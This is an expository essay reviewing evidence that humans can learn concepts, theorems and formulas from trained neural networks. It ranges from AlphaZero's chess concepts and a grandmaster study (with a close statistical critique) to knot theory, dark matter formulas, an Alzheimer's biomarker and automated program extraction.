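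In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) tested Leela's network on tactical puzzles with one clearly best line. They altered the activations on individual squares and measured how this changed the network's choice of next move. The effect was unusually large for squares where pieces would land later in the line. Altering a single attention-layer connection that carried information about a later move also had an unusually large effect. This is causal evidence that the network uses information about future moves. However, they could not say exactly what algorithm the network follows, and they tested only one line at a time.

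Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although how far it looks ahead depends strongly on the position. It also considers several lines. Lin and colleagues found that the network's two most likely moves depended on largely different features (7 per cent overlap on average), which also suggests that it evaluates candidate moves in parallel.

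The network's look-ahead does not always determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network favours the right move partway through its layers but later layers switch to another. The paper attributes this to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. If so, a network can contain a correct plan that never appears in its moves, and people could find it only by examining the network's internals.

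Similar planning occurs outside chess. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Using probes and interventions, they showed that the agent forms plans internally, by a process resembling a search that works forwards and backwards at the same time. Nobody had programmed the agent to use this method, but computer scientists already knew it, so this is another rediscovery.

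### Finding concepts without the internals

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) looked for concepts using only a program's evaluations of positions. A language model proposes a motif as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any position. The method, called BinProp, keeps the motif if it is true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones and doesn't overlap too much with motifs already kept. To explain a move, BinProp selects motifs that tend to be true after that move and false after a weaker one.

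The researchers tested explanations on three types of unseen position: good, bad and deceptively similar, meaning positions that closely resemble good ones but have lost the advantage. The score is the lowest accuracy on any of the three types. With the language model Fable 5, BinProp's motifs averaged 29.6 per cent in chess, compared with 3.1 per cent when the same model proposed explanations directly. An older method that uses probes for 21 concepts inside Leela scored 5.1 per cent. In Go, BinProp raised Fable 5's score from 15.9 to 31.4 per cent. Fifteen titled chess players preferred BinProp's explanations 60 per cent of the time, but the margin of error includes 50 per cent.

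These scores are low, but every motif is a rule that anyone can read and run, which is a clear advantage over an unnamed vector. Most of the rules describe familiar ideas, such as being ahead in material or having both bishops in chess, or having fewer stones in groups close to capture in Go. A few are unusual, such as one that counts material only in the center of the chessboard and another that compares how many of each side's legal moves risk losing the piece that moves.

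Press and Golubev don't claim that their motifs reproduce a chess program's reasoning. Their comparison doesn't settle whether people need the program's internals to find new concepts, because the older method probed for known concepts and they didn't test the vectors from AlphaZero. Language models learn largely from human writing, so the motifs these models propose are likely to stay close to ideas that people have already put into words. The vectors that Schut and colleagues extracted don't have this limitation, but people have to work out their meaning from examples.

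## Did grandmasters learn from the extracted concepts?

An earlier version of AlphaZero had improved by training on positions that illustrated each concept, and Schut and colleagues wanted to know whether people could learn from such positions too. They recruited four grandmasters from the top 0.004 per cent of ranked players. A chess blogger's post, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published paper does not identify which player got which result. Kramnik already knew AlphaZero well, having helped McGrath and colleagues study it.

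### Three rounds of puzzles

In the first phase, the grandmasters chose a move in each of a set of positions. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. In the third, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned positions to the first or third phase. They did not explain the concepts or say which positions illustrated the same one.

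Each player studied three or four of the thirteen concepts, and no two players studied the same one. Each phase had four puzzles per concept. According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 version of the paper, the players worked at home and had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. For a player with three concepts, and so twelve puzzles per phase, this allowed ten minutes to solve each puzzle and five to study each solution.

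The players chose a move and described their thinking. The researchers marked an answer as correct if the move matched AlphaZero's, unless the player's reasoning was wrong.

| Grandmaster | First phase | Third phase | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 6 |
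| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 21 |

The 2023 version gave only percentages, so the counts in this table were calculated from those and the number of puzzles. The published version gives the same counts, except for 7 out of 15 in the fourth grandmaster's last phase. This may be a misprint, because the paper gives that player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16, while 7 out of 15 would make it 9.

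### How much four players can show

All four players improved, which would happen one time in sixteen if each had been equally likely to get better or worse. Pooling the puzzles makes the result look a little stronger, because a difference as large as 13 against 24 would arise about 4 per cent of the time if teaching had no effect. That figure treats the attempts as independent, which they weren't, because each player made many of them and the puzzles came in groups of four.

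Five of the eleven extra correct answers came from the first grandmaster, who started at zero and so couldn't get worse. The other three together went from 13 to 19 correct out of 40, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

Schut and colleagues also analysed the results by concept. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and they call this gain statistically significant. The standard error estimates how much the average would vary across repeats of the study. The reported 0.12 looks too small, because even the most uniform gains and losses that fit their description give a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain would still be more than twice that. However, a simpler test that counts only whether each score rose or fell gives weaker evidence.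 If rises and falls were equally likely, ten changes would split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11 per cent of the time.

The researchers take the split as a sign that people could learn most of the concepts. A similar split would also be expected if no concept were easier to learn than any other. Suppose the chance of solving a puzzle rose from 25 to 46 per cent for every concept. With four puzzles per concept before and four after, scores would rise on about eight concepts, stay level on about three and fall on about two. We therefore can't tell from the results which concepts the players learned, or whether they learned separate concepts at all.

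The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study. The numbers are reasonably good evidence that the players agreed with AlphaZero more often in the third phase than in the first, but much weaker evidence about why they did.

### A bishop that goes the long way round

In one position from the paper's main example of a learned concept, White is about to bring out a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3 anyway.

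Black's pawn is now on h6 and can never go back, an easily missed gain for White. Black soon castles on that side of the board, where the pawn's advance has left the king less well protected. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, which players usually count as nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White then has the better position because Black's king is vulnerable, but there is no quick checkmate, so White brings out more pieces. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose.

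In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare the sacrifice of a pawn in front of White's king. The sacrifice gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. Players normally avoid this sacrifice because it exposes the king. The grandmaster understood the plan on seeing it and called the pawn move "not natural".

This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles in the first phase and two of the four new ones in the third. That gain could easily be luck. If the player could have solved exactly two of the eight puzzles without any teaching, randomly splitting the puzzles between the two phases would put both of those in the third phase 21 per cent of the time.

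It is also hard to say what the player would have learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. A player might pick up a pattern without being able to put it into words, but then the only way to check whether it is the pattern in AlphaZero's vector is to test the player on more puzzles.

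*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. The player found AlphaZero's move in one position, a pawn push to g4 on the right side of the board as White sees it, but missed a pawn push to a4, on the far left edge, in another. Grandmasters often consider such pushes, so the difficulty was probably in judging that a4 was better than the alternatives.

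*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* makes a similar point about the whole study, arguing that strong players often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject it because they miss a critical move further on. In the bishop example, the detour makes little sense to someone who hasn't seen that the queen sacrifice works with the pawn on h6 but fails with it on h7. On this view, AlphaZero found the move because it calculates better than the grandmasters, not because it had a concept they lacked. This explains the low scores in the first phase well, but it doesn't explain the improvement, since an hour of reading solutions wouldn't make a grandmaster much better at calculating.

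### Practice, taste and scoring

Other explanations could also account for the improvement, and the most ordinary is practice. By the third phase, the players had already spent three hours on the same kind of task and knew what sort of answer to look for.

The grandmasters had also seen AlphaZero's move in a dozen or more positions, and could have learned its general style of play. AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A player who noticed this could start looking for quiet moves and long-term sacrifices, and would then match AlphaZero more often, whatever the concept. The researchers acknowledge that the second phase may have primed the players in this way, but argue that top players should be harder to prime than weaker ones because they already search for unobvious ideas routinely. But AlphaZero's moves in these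 puzzles surprised even these players, so general advice about how its play differs from theirs could have been very useful. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together, so a general lesson was probably also easier to learn than three or four separate ones.

The scoring makes this problem worse. The researchers didn't exclude positions in which another move was almost as good as AlphaZero's. There, a player could find a good move in the first phase and get no credit, then learn to guess which good move was AlphaZero's choice. The score would rise although the player's chess had not improved. Marking answers by their reasoning guards against lucky guesses, but the marks then depend on the marker's judgement.

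Random assignment reduces the concern that puzzle difficulty skewed the results, because neither phase was harder by design. With only four puzzles per concept, though, one set could easily have been harder than the other, which adds a lot of noise to the results for single concepts. Some noise may also have lowered scores, and the researchers mention overthinking as a possible example.

A control group would have accounted for both practice and taste. Its members would have spent the same hour studying random positions from AlphaZero's games, then taken the same final test. Schut and colleagues ran this comparison only on the student network. Concept puzzles worked better than random positions, but they also improved the network's choices in general. If people also improve in this general way, that alone could explain the scores in the table.

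### Learning from engines' moves

People have learned from game-playing programs for decades without looking inside them. *Computers and chess masters* cites a study of the 1980s, when West German players had regular access to chess computers and Soviet players did not. The West Germans improved more, although the two countries differed in many other ways.

The best evidence comes from Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human moves rose after superhuman programs arrived. Players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before, and this novelty was associated with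 better decisions. According to Scientific American, the researchers tested whether players were just memorising the programs' sequences and found that memorisation could not fully explain the improvement.

The evidence from Go players and the Korean army suggests that the improvement began when people could run a strong engine themselves, not with AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Such an engine displays its estimate of who is winning and the lines of play it is searching, so players can try their own move and see the engine's reply. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) concludes that seeing an AI's reasoning process seems to improve human decisions. "Reasoning" here means the evaluations and lines on the screen, not the network's activations.

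TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who regularly trains with AI, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the data of Shin and colleagues point to a minimal effect on human performance. The disagreement with Shin and colleagues is partly about how to measure improvement. Like Schut and colleagues, they judged people by a machine's preferences, so a player who copies an engine's style will score better even if human opponents could never have exploited the old style. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that professionals' moves have matched those of a superhuman program much more often since 2017. The same kind of agreement rose in the grandmaster study, but in Go it rose without anyone extracting a concept.

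Copying Go programs has not made the best human players as strong as the programs. Lantz, in *go lives*, describes a match that Shin Jinseo, the top professional, won two games to one against the program KataGo, but only with a two-stone head start. Live in the Future puts this advantage at 18 points or slightly more at the start of each game. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds.

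In chess, the new programs made less difference. *Computers and chess masters* examined over 11.6 million decisions by elite players, including the world's top 20 from 1985 to 2021, and found that the quality of their moves improved steadily, with no significant effect so far from engines based on neural networks. But AlphaZero clearly had some influence. DeepMind published ten of its games in December 2017 and another 200 a year later, and Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that it had made him a very different player in style.

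The contrast with Go is probably because top chess players already had engines they couldn't beat by the early 2000s, whereas Go players had nothing comparable until 2017. Chess players may have had less left to gain. Alternatively, AlphaZero's best ideas may be hard to pick up from its games, in which case concept extraction could help where ordinary study has not.

### Whether the internals helped

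The grandmasters saw only positions and lines of play from AlphaZero's outputs, not its vectors or activations. The researchers used the internals only to choose the puzzles and group them by concept. To show that looking inside AlphaZero helped, they would have to show that this selection taught the players more than a good selection made from outputs alone.

The experiment on the student network is the only evidence on whether the concept vectors improved the teaching, and its comparison was weak because it used random positions that only had to involve a meaningful plan. A chess coach would choose more carefully. A stronger comparison would use the positions that the researchers' first filter selected, where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. These positions are likely to be difficult and instructive, and anyone who can run both versions can find them without examining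 activations. If puzzles from that collection taught players just as much in any order, the concept vectors would have added nothing.

Examining a network's internals is useful because they can group positions that look unrelated. A coach who sorts puzzles by familiar themes, such as sacrifices or attacks on the king, probably wouldn't put the bishop detour and the quiet queen move together. If studying them together helps a player solve a third position of the same kind, the grouping contains information that people didn't have. The grandmaster study was well suited to testing this, but it had no comparison group of players who studied the same puzzles ungrouped.

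### An experiment that could settle it

A better study would give three groups of players the same amount of study time. One group would study puzzles chosen by concept vector, another hard positions chosen using only AlphaZero's outputs, and the third random positions from AlphaZero's games. All three would then take the same tests on both the studied concepts and others. Learning a specific concept should help mainly with new puzzles for that concept, while learning AlphaZero's general style of play should help about equally with all the puzzles.

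Several players should study each concept, half of them with the first and last sets of puzzles swapped, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. A strong engine could score each move by how much it reduces the chance of winning, which would give credit to good alternatives. A second test some weeks later would show whether the learning lasts. Nobody has reported whether the four grandmasters remembered what they learned or played better because of it.

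Such a study would need many more people. If random positions raised scores to 35 per cent on the final test and concept puzzles raised them to 46 per cent, each group would need about 310 attempts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. That would take 24 players per group with thirteen puzzles each, and more because attempts by the same player are related. Brinkmann and colleagues had a proper control group in their machine-taught game, but they didn't need world-class participants.

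Finding enough world-class players is the main obstacle. Schut and colleagues chose top players because of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best when a task is just beyond what they can do without help. They suspected that only the strongest players' knowledge would be close enough to AlphaZero's for them to learn from examples. Weaker players might need explanations, or a chance to try moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which the researchers suggest as a next step.

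No larger or controlled version of the study seems to have appeared. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises a book excerpt by the reporter Grace Huckins, published on 30 November. The excerpt still relies on the four grandmasters as the test of Been Kim's approach to teaching people what networks have learned. According to the excerpt, the grandmasters' comments suggested some explicit understanding of AlphaZero's ideas, but it is difficult to tell how complete it was.

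Outsiders can't check the original scoring because Schut and colleagues withheld the players' individual answers for privacy reasons. But they published all the puzzles they gave the grandmasters, so another team could use them to test new players with a proper control group.

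## Have networks trained on scientific data taught scientists anything?

The grandmasters learned from a program that plays chess better than anyone, so researchers could grade the grandmasters' answers against its moves. Scientists rarely have such a reliable source of correct answers. If a network predicts which patients have a disease, it may be responding to the disease or to how the hospital collected the samples, and researchers can't tell which from its accuracy alone. They therefore need to confirm any idea they take from a network separately, with a proof if it is mathematical and with new data or experiments if it is about nature.

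Scientists have also usually learned something less than an algorithm from these networks. In the best-documented cases, people used a network to find which quantities to look at, then worked out for themselves how those quantities were related.

### The signature of a knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is bent or stretched, as long as it isn't cut. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others are geometric. The space around most knots has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, and its volume and certain other measurements are invariants. The two kinds come from different branches of mathematics, and mathematicians knew of few connections between them.

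Davies, Veličković and colleagues, a team that included DeepMind researchers and university mathematicians, suspected that a knot's geometry could predict its signature. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), they used standard software to compute invariants for about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random knot diagrams with 80 crossings. They then trained a network with three layers of 300 neurons to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. It was right for 78 per cent of the unseen test knots, compared with a baseline of 25 per cent. Its wrong answers were all off by 2, the smallest possible error, because a knot's signature is always even.

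This suggested that a relationship existed but didn't show what it was. To find out which measurements mattered, the researchers used a method called attribution, calculating how much the network's loss would change if each input changed slightly and averaging the size of this effect over the whole dataset. The three numbers with the largest effects all describe the surface of a tube around the knot. Two make up the complex number μ, which represents a trip once around the tube, and the third is λ, the length of a trip along it. A new network that received only these three numbers did about as well as the original.

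The mathematicians then found a better way to combine them, which they named the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ),

where Re means the real part of a complex number. With the made-up values λ = 10 and μ = 0.5 + i, the ratio is 4 − 8i, so the slope is 4. The signature tends to be about half the slope, which here would be 2. A simple linear model that used only the slope matched the network's 78 per cent accuracy. The slope also has a geometric meaning. Someone who sets off across the tube's surface at right angles to the loop around it will eventually meet that loop again, having travelled once along the knot minus some multiple of the trip around the tube. That multiple is the slope.

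### A false conjecture and a theorem

Davies and colleagues first conjectured that for every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ − slope| < c₁·vol + c₂,

where σ is the signature, vol is the volume, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. Several large datasets agreed with this. But the mathematicians also built knots by weaving strands in repeating patterns and joining the ends, specifically to try to break the conjecture. They generated about 36,000 of these, and the conjecture turned out to be false.

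They then proved a weaker statement, that for some constant c,

|2σ − slope| ≤ c·vol/inj³.

The injectivity radius, inj, is small when the space around the knot contains very short closed paths. It was among the next most important measurements in the attribution results. The formula allows a larger gap between 2σ and the slope when inj is small, because it divides by inj³. This multiplies the limit by 8 if inj is 0.5 and by 1,000 if inj is 0.1. In practice, inj is seldom very small, even for knots with a large volume. The data show that c must be at least 0.23392, and the researchers think it may be no more than 0.3.

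Because the theorem has been proved, people can accept it without trusting the network or knowing how it works. Nobody recovered the network's algorithm. Attribution uses the weights to measure how sensitive the network's output is to each input, but it doesn't reveal the steps in between. Even the matching accuracy of 78 per cent is weak evidence that the network calculates the slope, because two methods can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. The researchers did use a trained network to discover a new theorem, but they hardly needed its internals, since they could also have ranked the measurements without the weights, by leaving out inputs and training again.

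The same paper contains a result about permutations that relied more on attribution. Each pair of permutations has an associated polynomial, called a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial. According to a conjecture about 40 years old, this polynomial can be calculated from a certain graph of the permutations that lie between the two, even without its labels. These graphs can have hundreds of thousands of nodes, too many for people to develop much intuition about them.

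Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial from the graph, then looked at which nodes its predictions depended on most. Edges of one kind appeared among those nodes more often than expected, although the network never received the labels that distinguish them. While trying to explain this, the mathematicians discovered that every such graph splits into a hypercube and a graph from the next smaller family of permutations. They proved a formula that computes the polynomial from these two parts. Their proof splits the graph in one particular way that requires the labels. In all of the roughly three million cases they checked, the formula worked for every way of splitting the graph. If this is true in general, the old conjecture is true for permutations.

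People have used computers to look for patterns in mathematical data since the 1960s, and much of this work continues that tradition. Networks can also detect complicated relationships that nobody has written down. A mathematician can train one in a few hours to see whether a suspected relationship exists, and drop the idea if the predictions are poor. But mathematicians chose both questions, defined the slope and wrote the proofs.

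### Formulas from a network's messages

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, extracted explicit formulas from inside a trained neural network. Their method, now called symbolic distillation, begins with a network whose parts resemble the parts of a physical theory. When the network models moving particles, one part computes a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and another part uses the total to predict the particle's acceleration. In Newtonian physics, the message would correspond to the force between two particles.

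After training the network, the researchers recorded the inputs and outputs of each part and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted them. This method, called symbolic regression, usually fails on complicated data because there are too many possible formulas. If each of two functions could have any of a billion forms, a search for both at once would have to consider 10¹⁸ combinations. Once a network has learned the two functions separately, the search has to consider only two billion forms.

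They tested the method on simulated particles with known forces. For particles joined by springs, it returned

0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025,

where r is the distance between two particles and Δx and Δy are its horizontal and vertical parts. Apart from rounding and the tiny constant, this equals (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). It is zero when r = 1, the length at which the simulated springs neither push nor pull, and otherwise it is a weighted sum of the two components of the spring force.

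The messages looked like forces only if the researchers took steps to keep them simple. With gravity-like forces in two dimensions, a weighted sum of the true force components explained 99 per cent of the variation in the main messages when training penalised large messages, but less than 1 per cent without the penalty. With electric charges the penalty didn't help, and the researchers had to limit each message to two numbers. They could choose that limit because they already knew the forces had two components. They would probably have learned nothing about the force from an ordinary network trained on the same particles.

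### The dark matter formula

Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter, which makes up about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe, gathers in clumps called halos. The researchers took 215,854 halos from a simulation of the universe and trained a network to use the masses, positions and velocities of nearby halos to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is. A prediction of 0 means average density, and 1 means twice the average.

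Only one number in the network's messages turned out to carry information. The formulas fitted to it and to the rest of the network gave

density = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M),

where M is the halo's own mass and e adds up a contribution from every neighbour:

(C₄ + neighbour's mass)/(C₅ + (C₆ × distance)^C₇).

The Cs are constants fitted to the data. The researchers compared the new formula with one designed by hand, which adds up the masses of all halos within a fixed distance. In the new formula, a neighbour's influence fades gradually with distance. Its average error was 0.0882, 27 per cent lower than the hand-designed formula's 0.121. Some of this improvement may come from flexibility, since the new formula has seven adjustable constants and the old one has three.

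A better test is to try the formula on halos unlike those it came from. The researchers repeated the whole procedure without the densest fifth of the halos and obtained a formula of the same form. On the halos they had left out, the network's average error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. So the formula captured a regularity that the network applied less reliably. This is good evidence that the formula describes the simulation, but the test didn't use observations of the real universe. Cranmer and colleagues could explain why nearby mass should count for more, but they found the formula's other differences from the hand-made one "less clear" and left their interpretation for later.

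Six years on, the dark matter formula is still a leading example of a discovery by this method. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, cite it in support of symbolic distillation, which they call "underexplored". They have also released software that makes the method easier to use. Their own physics experiments recover known laws and solutions. In one experiment, on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, they replaced part of a network with fitted formulas. The version with formulas predicted better than the original network, averaged over 200 new trajectories. However, the formulas were not Lorenz's equations, partly because the network had learned its own coordinate system.

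Tan and colleagues also describe a failure that Vafa and others reported in 2025. Transformers trained on the motions of planets predicted them accurately, but symbolic regression on those predictions produced different force laws for different samples instead of Newton's law of gravitation. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a network contains a general law for people to find. Cranmer and colleagues succeeded with particles after building in the assumptions that objects act on one another in pairs and that their effects add up, which are a large part of Newton's law.

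### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported a possible medical discovery. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a study of Pleiades, a Prima Mente model with seven billion weights. Pleiades was trained on human DNA and on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that affects which genes are active. Prima Mente had used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from the loose fragments of DNA that dead cells leave in the blood. To do this, the company trained a separate classifier on Pleiades' activations, using blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

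Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, so the researchers expected the model to rely on methylation. Probes showed that the model's last layer contained information about both the methylation and the length of each fragment. To see which of these the diagnosis depended on, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of feature dictionary that others had trained on Leela's chess network. They then used attribution to identify nine features responsible for most of the model's ability to classify patients, all strongly correlated with fragment length.

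The researchers next tested whether fragment length was useful without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 genome regions, which gave 2,478 candidates. They repeatedly resampled the 81 people, kept the 11 candidates that were useful in at least 90 per cent of the samples, and combined them in a simple statistical model. They then tested the model on 25 people from a separate study, who differed from the original group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them.

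The results below are reported as AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Information used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All of these | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

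Fragment length probably contains some information about the disease, since the bottom of its interval is above 0.5. But 25 people are too few to show how much, and the intervals for length and methylation overlap too widely to establish that length works better. The combined model did no better than chance on data from people with Parkinson's disease (0.51). Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a model that generalizes poorly to new datasets would fail in the same way.

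Nobody has yet shown why fragment length would be related to Alzheimer's. The researchers acknowledge that the link may reflect a difference in how the samples were collected, and that a biological explanation would need laboratory experiments, which they did not do. In January they were testing the result on larger groups. The same write-up calls the work "an early proof-of-concept". That description is more accurate than the one in Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, which presents the work as the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data).

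Even if the result holds, it is only partly new. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths for early detection, though according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically tried them for Alzheimer's. A biologist who knew the cancer research could have tested the idea without a neural network. The network's internals gave researchers a reason to try this idea before many others. Goodfire calls this "hypothesis triage", which seems fair. The internals also mattered more than they did for the knots, because fragment length was only one of many properties Pleiades could have relied on, and the researchers had expected a different one.

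### Features that biologists already know

Most features that researchers can name in biological models match existing knowledge, partly because researchers use existing labels to identify features. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (Haque, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on models that generate antibodies, the proteins that recognise viruses and other targets. The main model had 17 million weights, and its autoencoder's training data included 1.8 million antibody sequences.

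The researchers looked for features in the model that marked the parts of an antibody that bind to its target, or the inherited gene segments it came from, and found both. A simple classifier could use the features to tell, with 99 per cent accuracy, which binding region, if any, a position belonged to. The result shows that the model had learned some real biology, but it adds nothing to what people know about antibodies, because biologists already knew how to label these regions and genes.

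Haque and colleagues also tried to make the model generate antibodies from a chosen gene segment by strengthening the matching feature. This often didn't work, even for features that matched the gene closely. Another type of autoencoder, which arranges features from general to specific, found features that did control the output, but their activity was harder to interpret. A close match with a biological property therefore doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

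Goodfire is working with the Mayo Clinic on models of the genome, hoping to find biological relationships that people don't yet understand. The company also claims state-of-the-art accuracy at predicting which genetic variants cause disease, based on 839,000 variants from a public database. If that is correct, doctors may get better predictions, but researchers would still have to work out what the model has learned about those variants that is new to them.

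### Designs that physicists cannot explain

The physicist Mario Krenn has spent about a decade on a related problem. When he was a student in Vienna, he and his colleagues could not find an arrangement of laboratory equipment that would produce a quantum effect they wanted. The University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments* (2026) recounts that he wrote a program in a few hours to try combinations of the available components, left it running overnight, and had a proposed solution by morning. In 2016 the program, MELVIN, produced a result that made no sense to him. Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* reports that he first thought the program had a bug.

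Krenn worries that such programs solve problems without adding to anyone's understanding. He, Arlt, Duan and colleagues write in *Meta-designing quantum experiments with language models* (2026) that the solutions "offer little insight into the underlying physical principles". A later case involves detectors such as LIGO, which measure faint ripples in space called gravitational waves. Quanta Magazine describes how Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, looked for better designs with software that Krenn had first created for quantum experiments. The software found one, but nobody understands why it works, according to Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* ("AI designs experiments that no human understands any more").

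These designs are lists of lasers, mirrors and other components rather than patterns in a network's weights, so a physicist can inspect every part and calculate what the whole arrangement does. But physicists still lack an explanation of why the parts work together, which they would need to design the next experiment themselves. Mathematicians have had a similar difficulty with proofs written by AI. Landymore (2026), writing for the news site Futurism, reports that they were still working through a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, because it was hard to follow. People who recover an algorithm from a network could likewise have every step written out without knowing why it works.

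Some physicists are less concerned. In *AI's black box problem* (2026), Malone quotes the theorist David Sutherland, who thinks it matters more that others can reproduce a result than that anyone can interpret the model behind it. Reproducibility is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to believe a result, but it doesn't address Krenn's complaint, which is about correct solutions. Adhikari is more hopeful and thinks people can begin to learn from these designs.

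Krenn's group has proposed a way to make that easier. Arlt and colleagues trained a language model to write code that generates designs, instead of producing one design at a time. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026) presents this as a way for researchers to understand unusual solutions faster. For example, if each extra particle in an experiment requires the same two additional components, that pattern is hard to see among the dozens of parts in a single large design. A program that produces designs of every size has to contain the pattern as a rule, probably as a loop that a physicist can read and study by itself.

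According to Physics World, a model of this kind doesn't check its own output, so researchers have to calculate whether each design produces the intended quantum state. The method also works only when one short program covers many cases, and a one-off design would remain as puzzling as before. The physicists learn from the code the model writes, not from the model's internals.

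## Can the extraction be automated and scaled up?

The language model that Arlt and colleagues trained writes code that physicists can read. Getting readable code out of a network's weights is harder, and researchers have recovered most algorithms so far through a lot of manual work. Lutz and colleagues, for example, simplified EAGLE's weights stage by stage. Most of the networks were also small, and people usually already knew a good solution to the task, so they had an idea of what to look for. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out that this reliance on human effort raises doubts about applying the approach to larger models, and they tried to automate the whole process.

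### From a trained network to a program

The MIPS method works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a state at each step. It searches for a very small network that performs the task perfectly, then simplifies the weights, which is possible because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. Next, it tries to relabel the network's states as whole numbers or bits. For example, if a state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel the values 1, 2, 4 and 5. It then lists which state follows which in a table, looks for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table, and writes them as a Python program.

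For a network trained to add binary numbers, the states formed four tight clusters. MIPS represented these as two bits, one for the output and one for the carry. Its program adds each pair of digits to the carry from the previous pair, a method called a ripple-carry adder. The researchers then used verification software to prove that the program correctly adds any binary numbers, including ones they had not tested.

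MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which received examples of inputs and outputs instead of a network, solved 30, and it failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. GPT-4 Turbo is long outdated, so this is weak evidence about current language models. The benchmark included only tasks that the networks had learned perfectly, and many were very simple, such as repeating the number two places back. MIPS succeeded at running totals modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8.

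In some cases, the search for a formula failed because noise had put a few wrong entries in a table, although a person could often guess the rule from the same table. In others, the extraction failed because the network tracked a continuous quantity, which whole-number labels can't express.

A correct program can also be hard to understand. Without the simplification step, the program for adding up the last five numbers gave the right answers but updated its variables with formulas such as b − c − d − e + x + 480, which don't show a reader the method. The simplified version, also correct, stored the last five numbers and added them.

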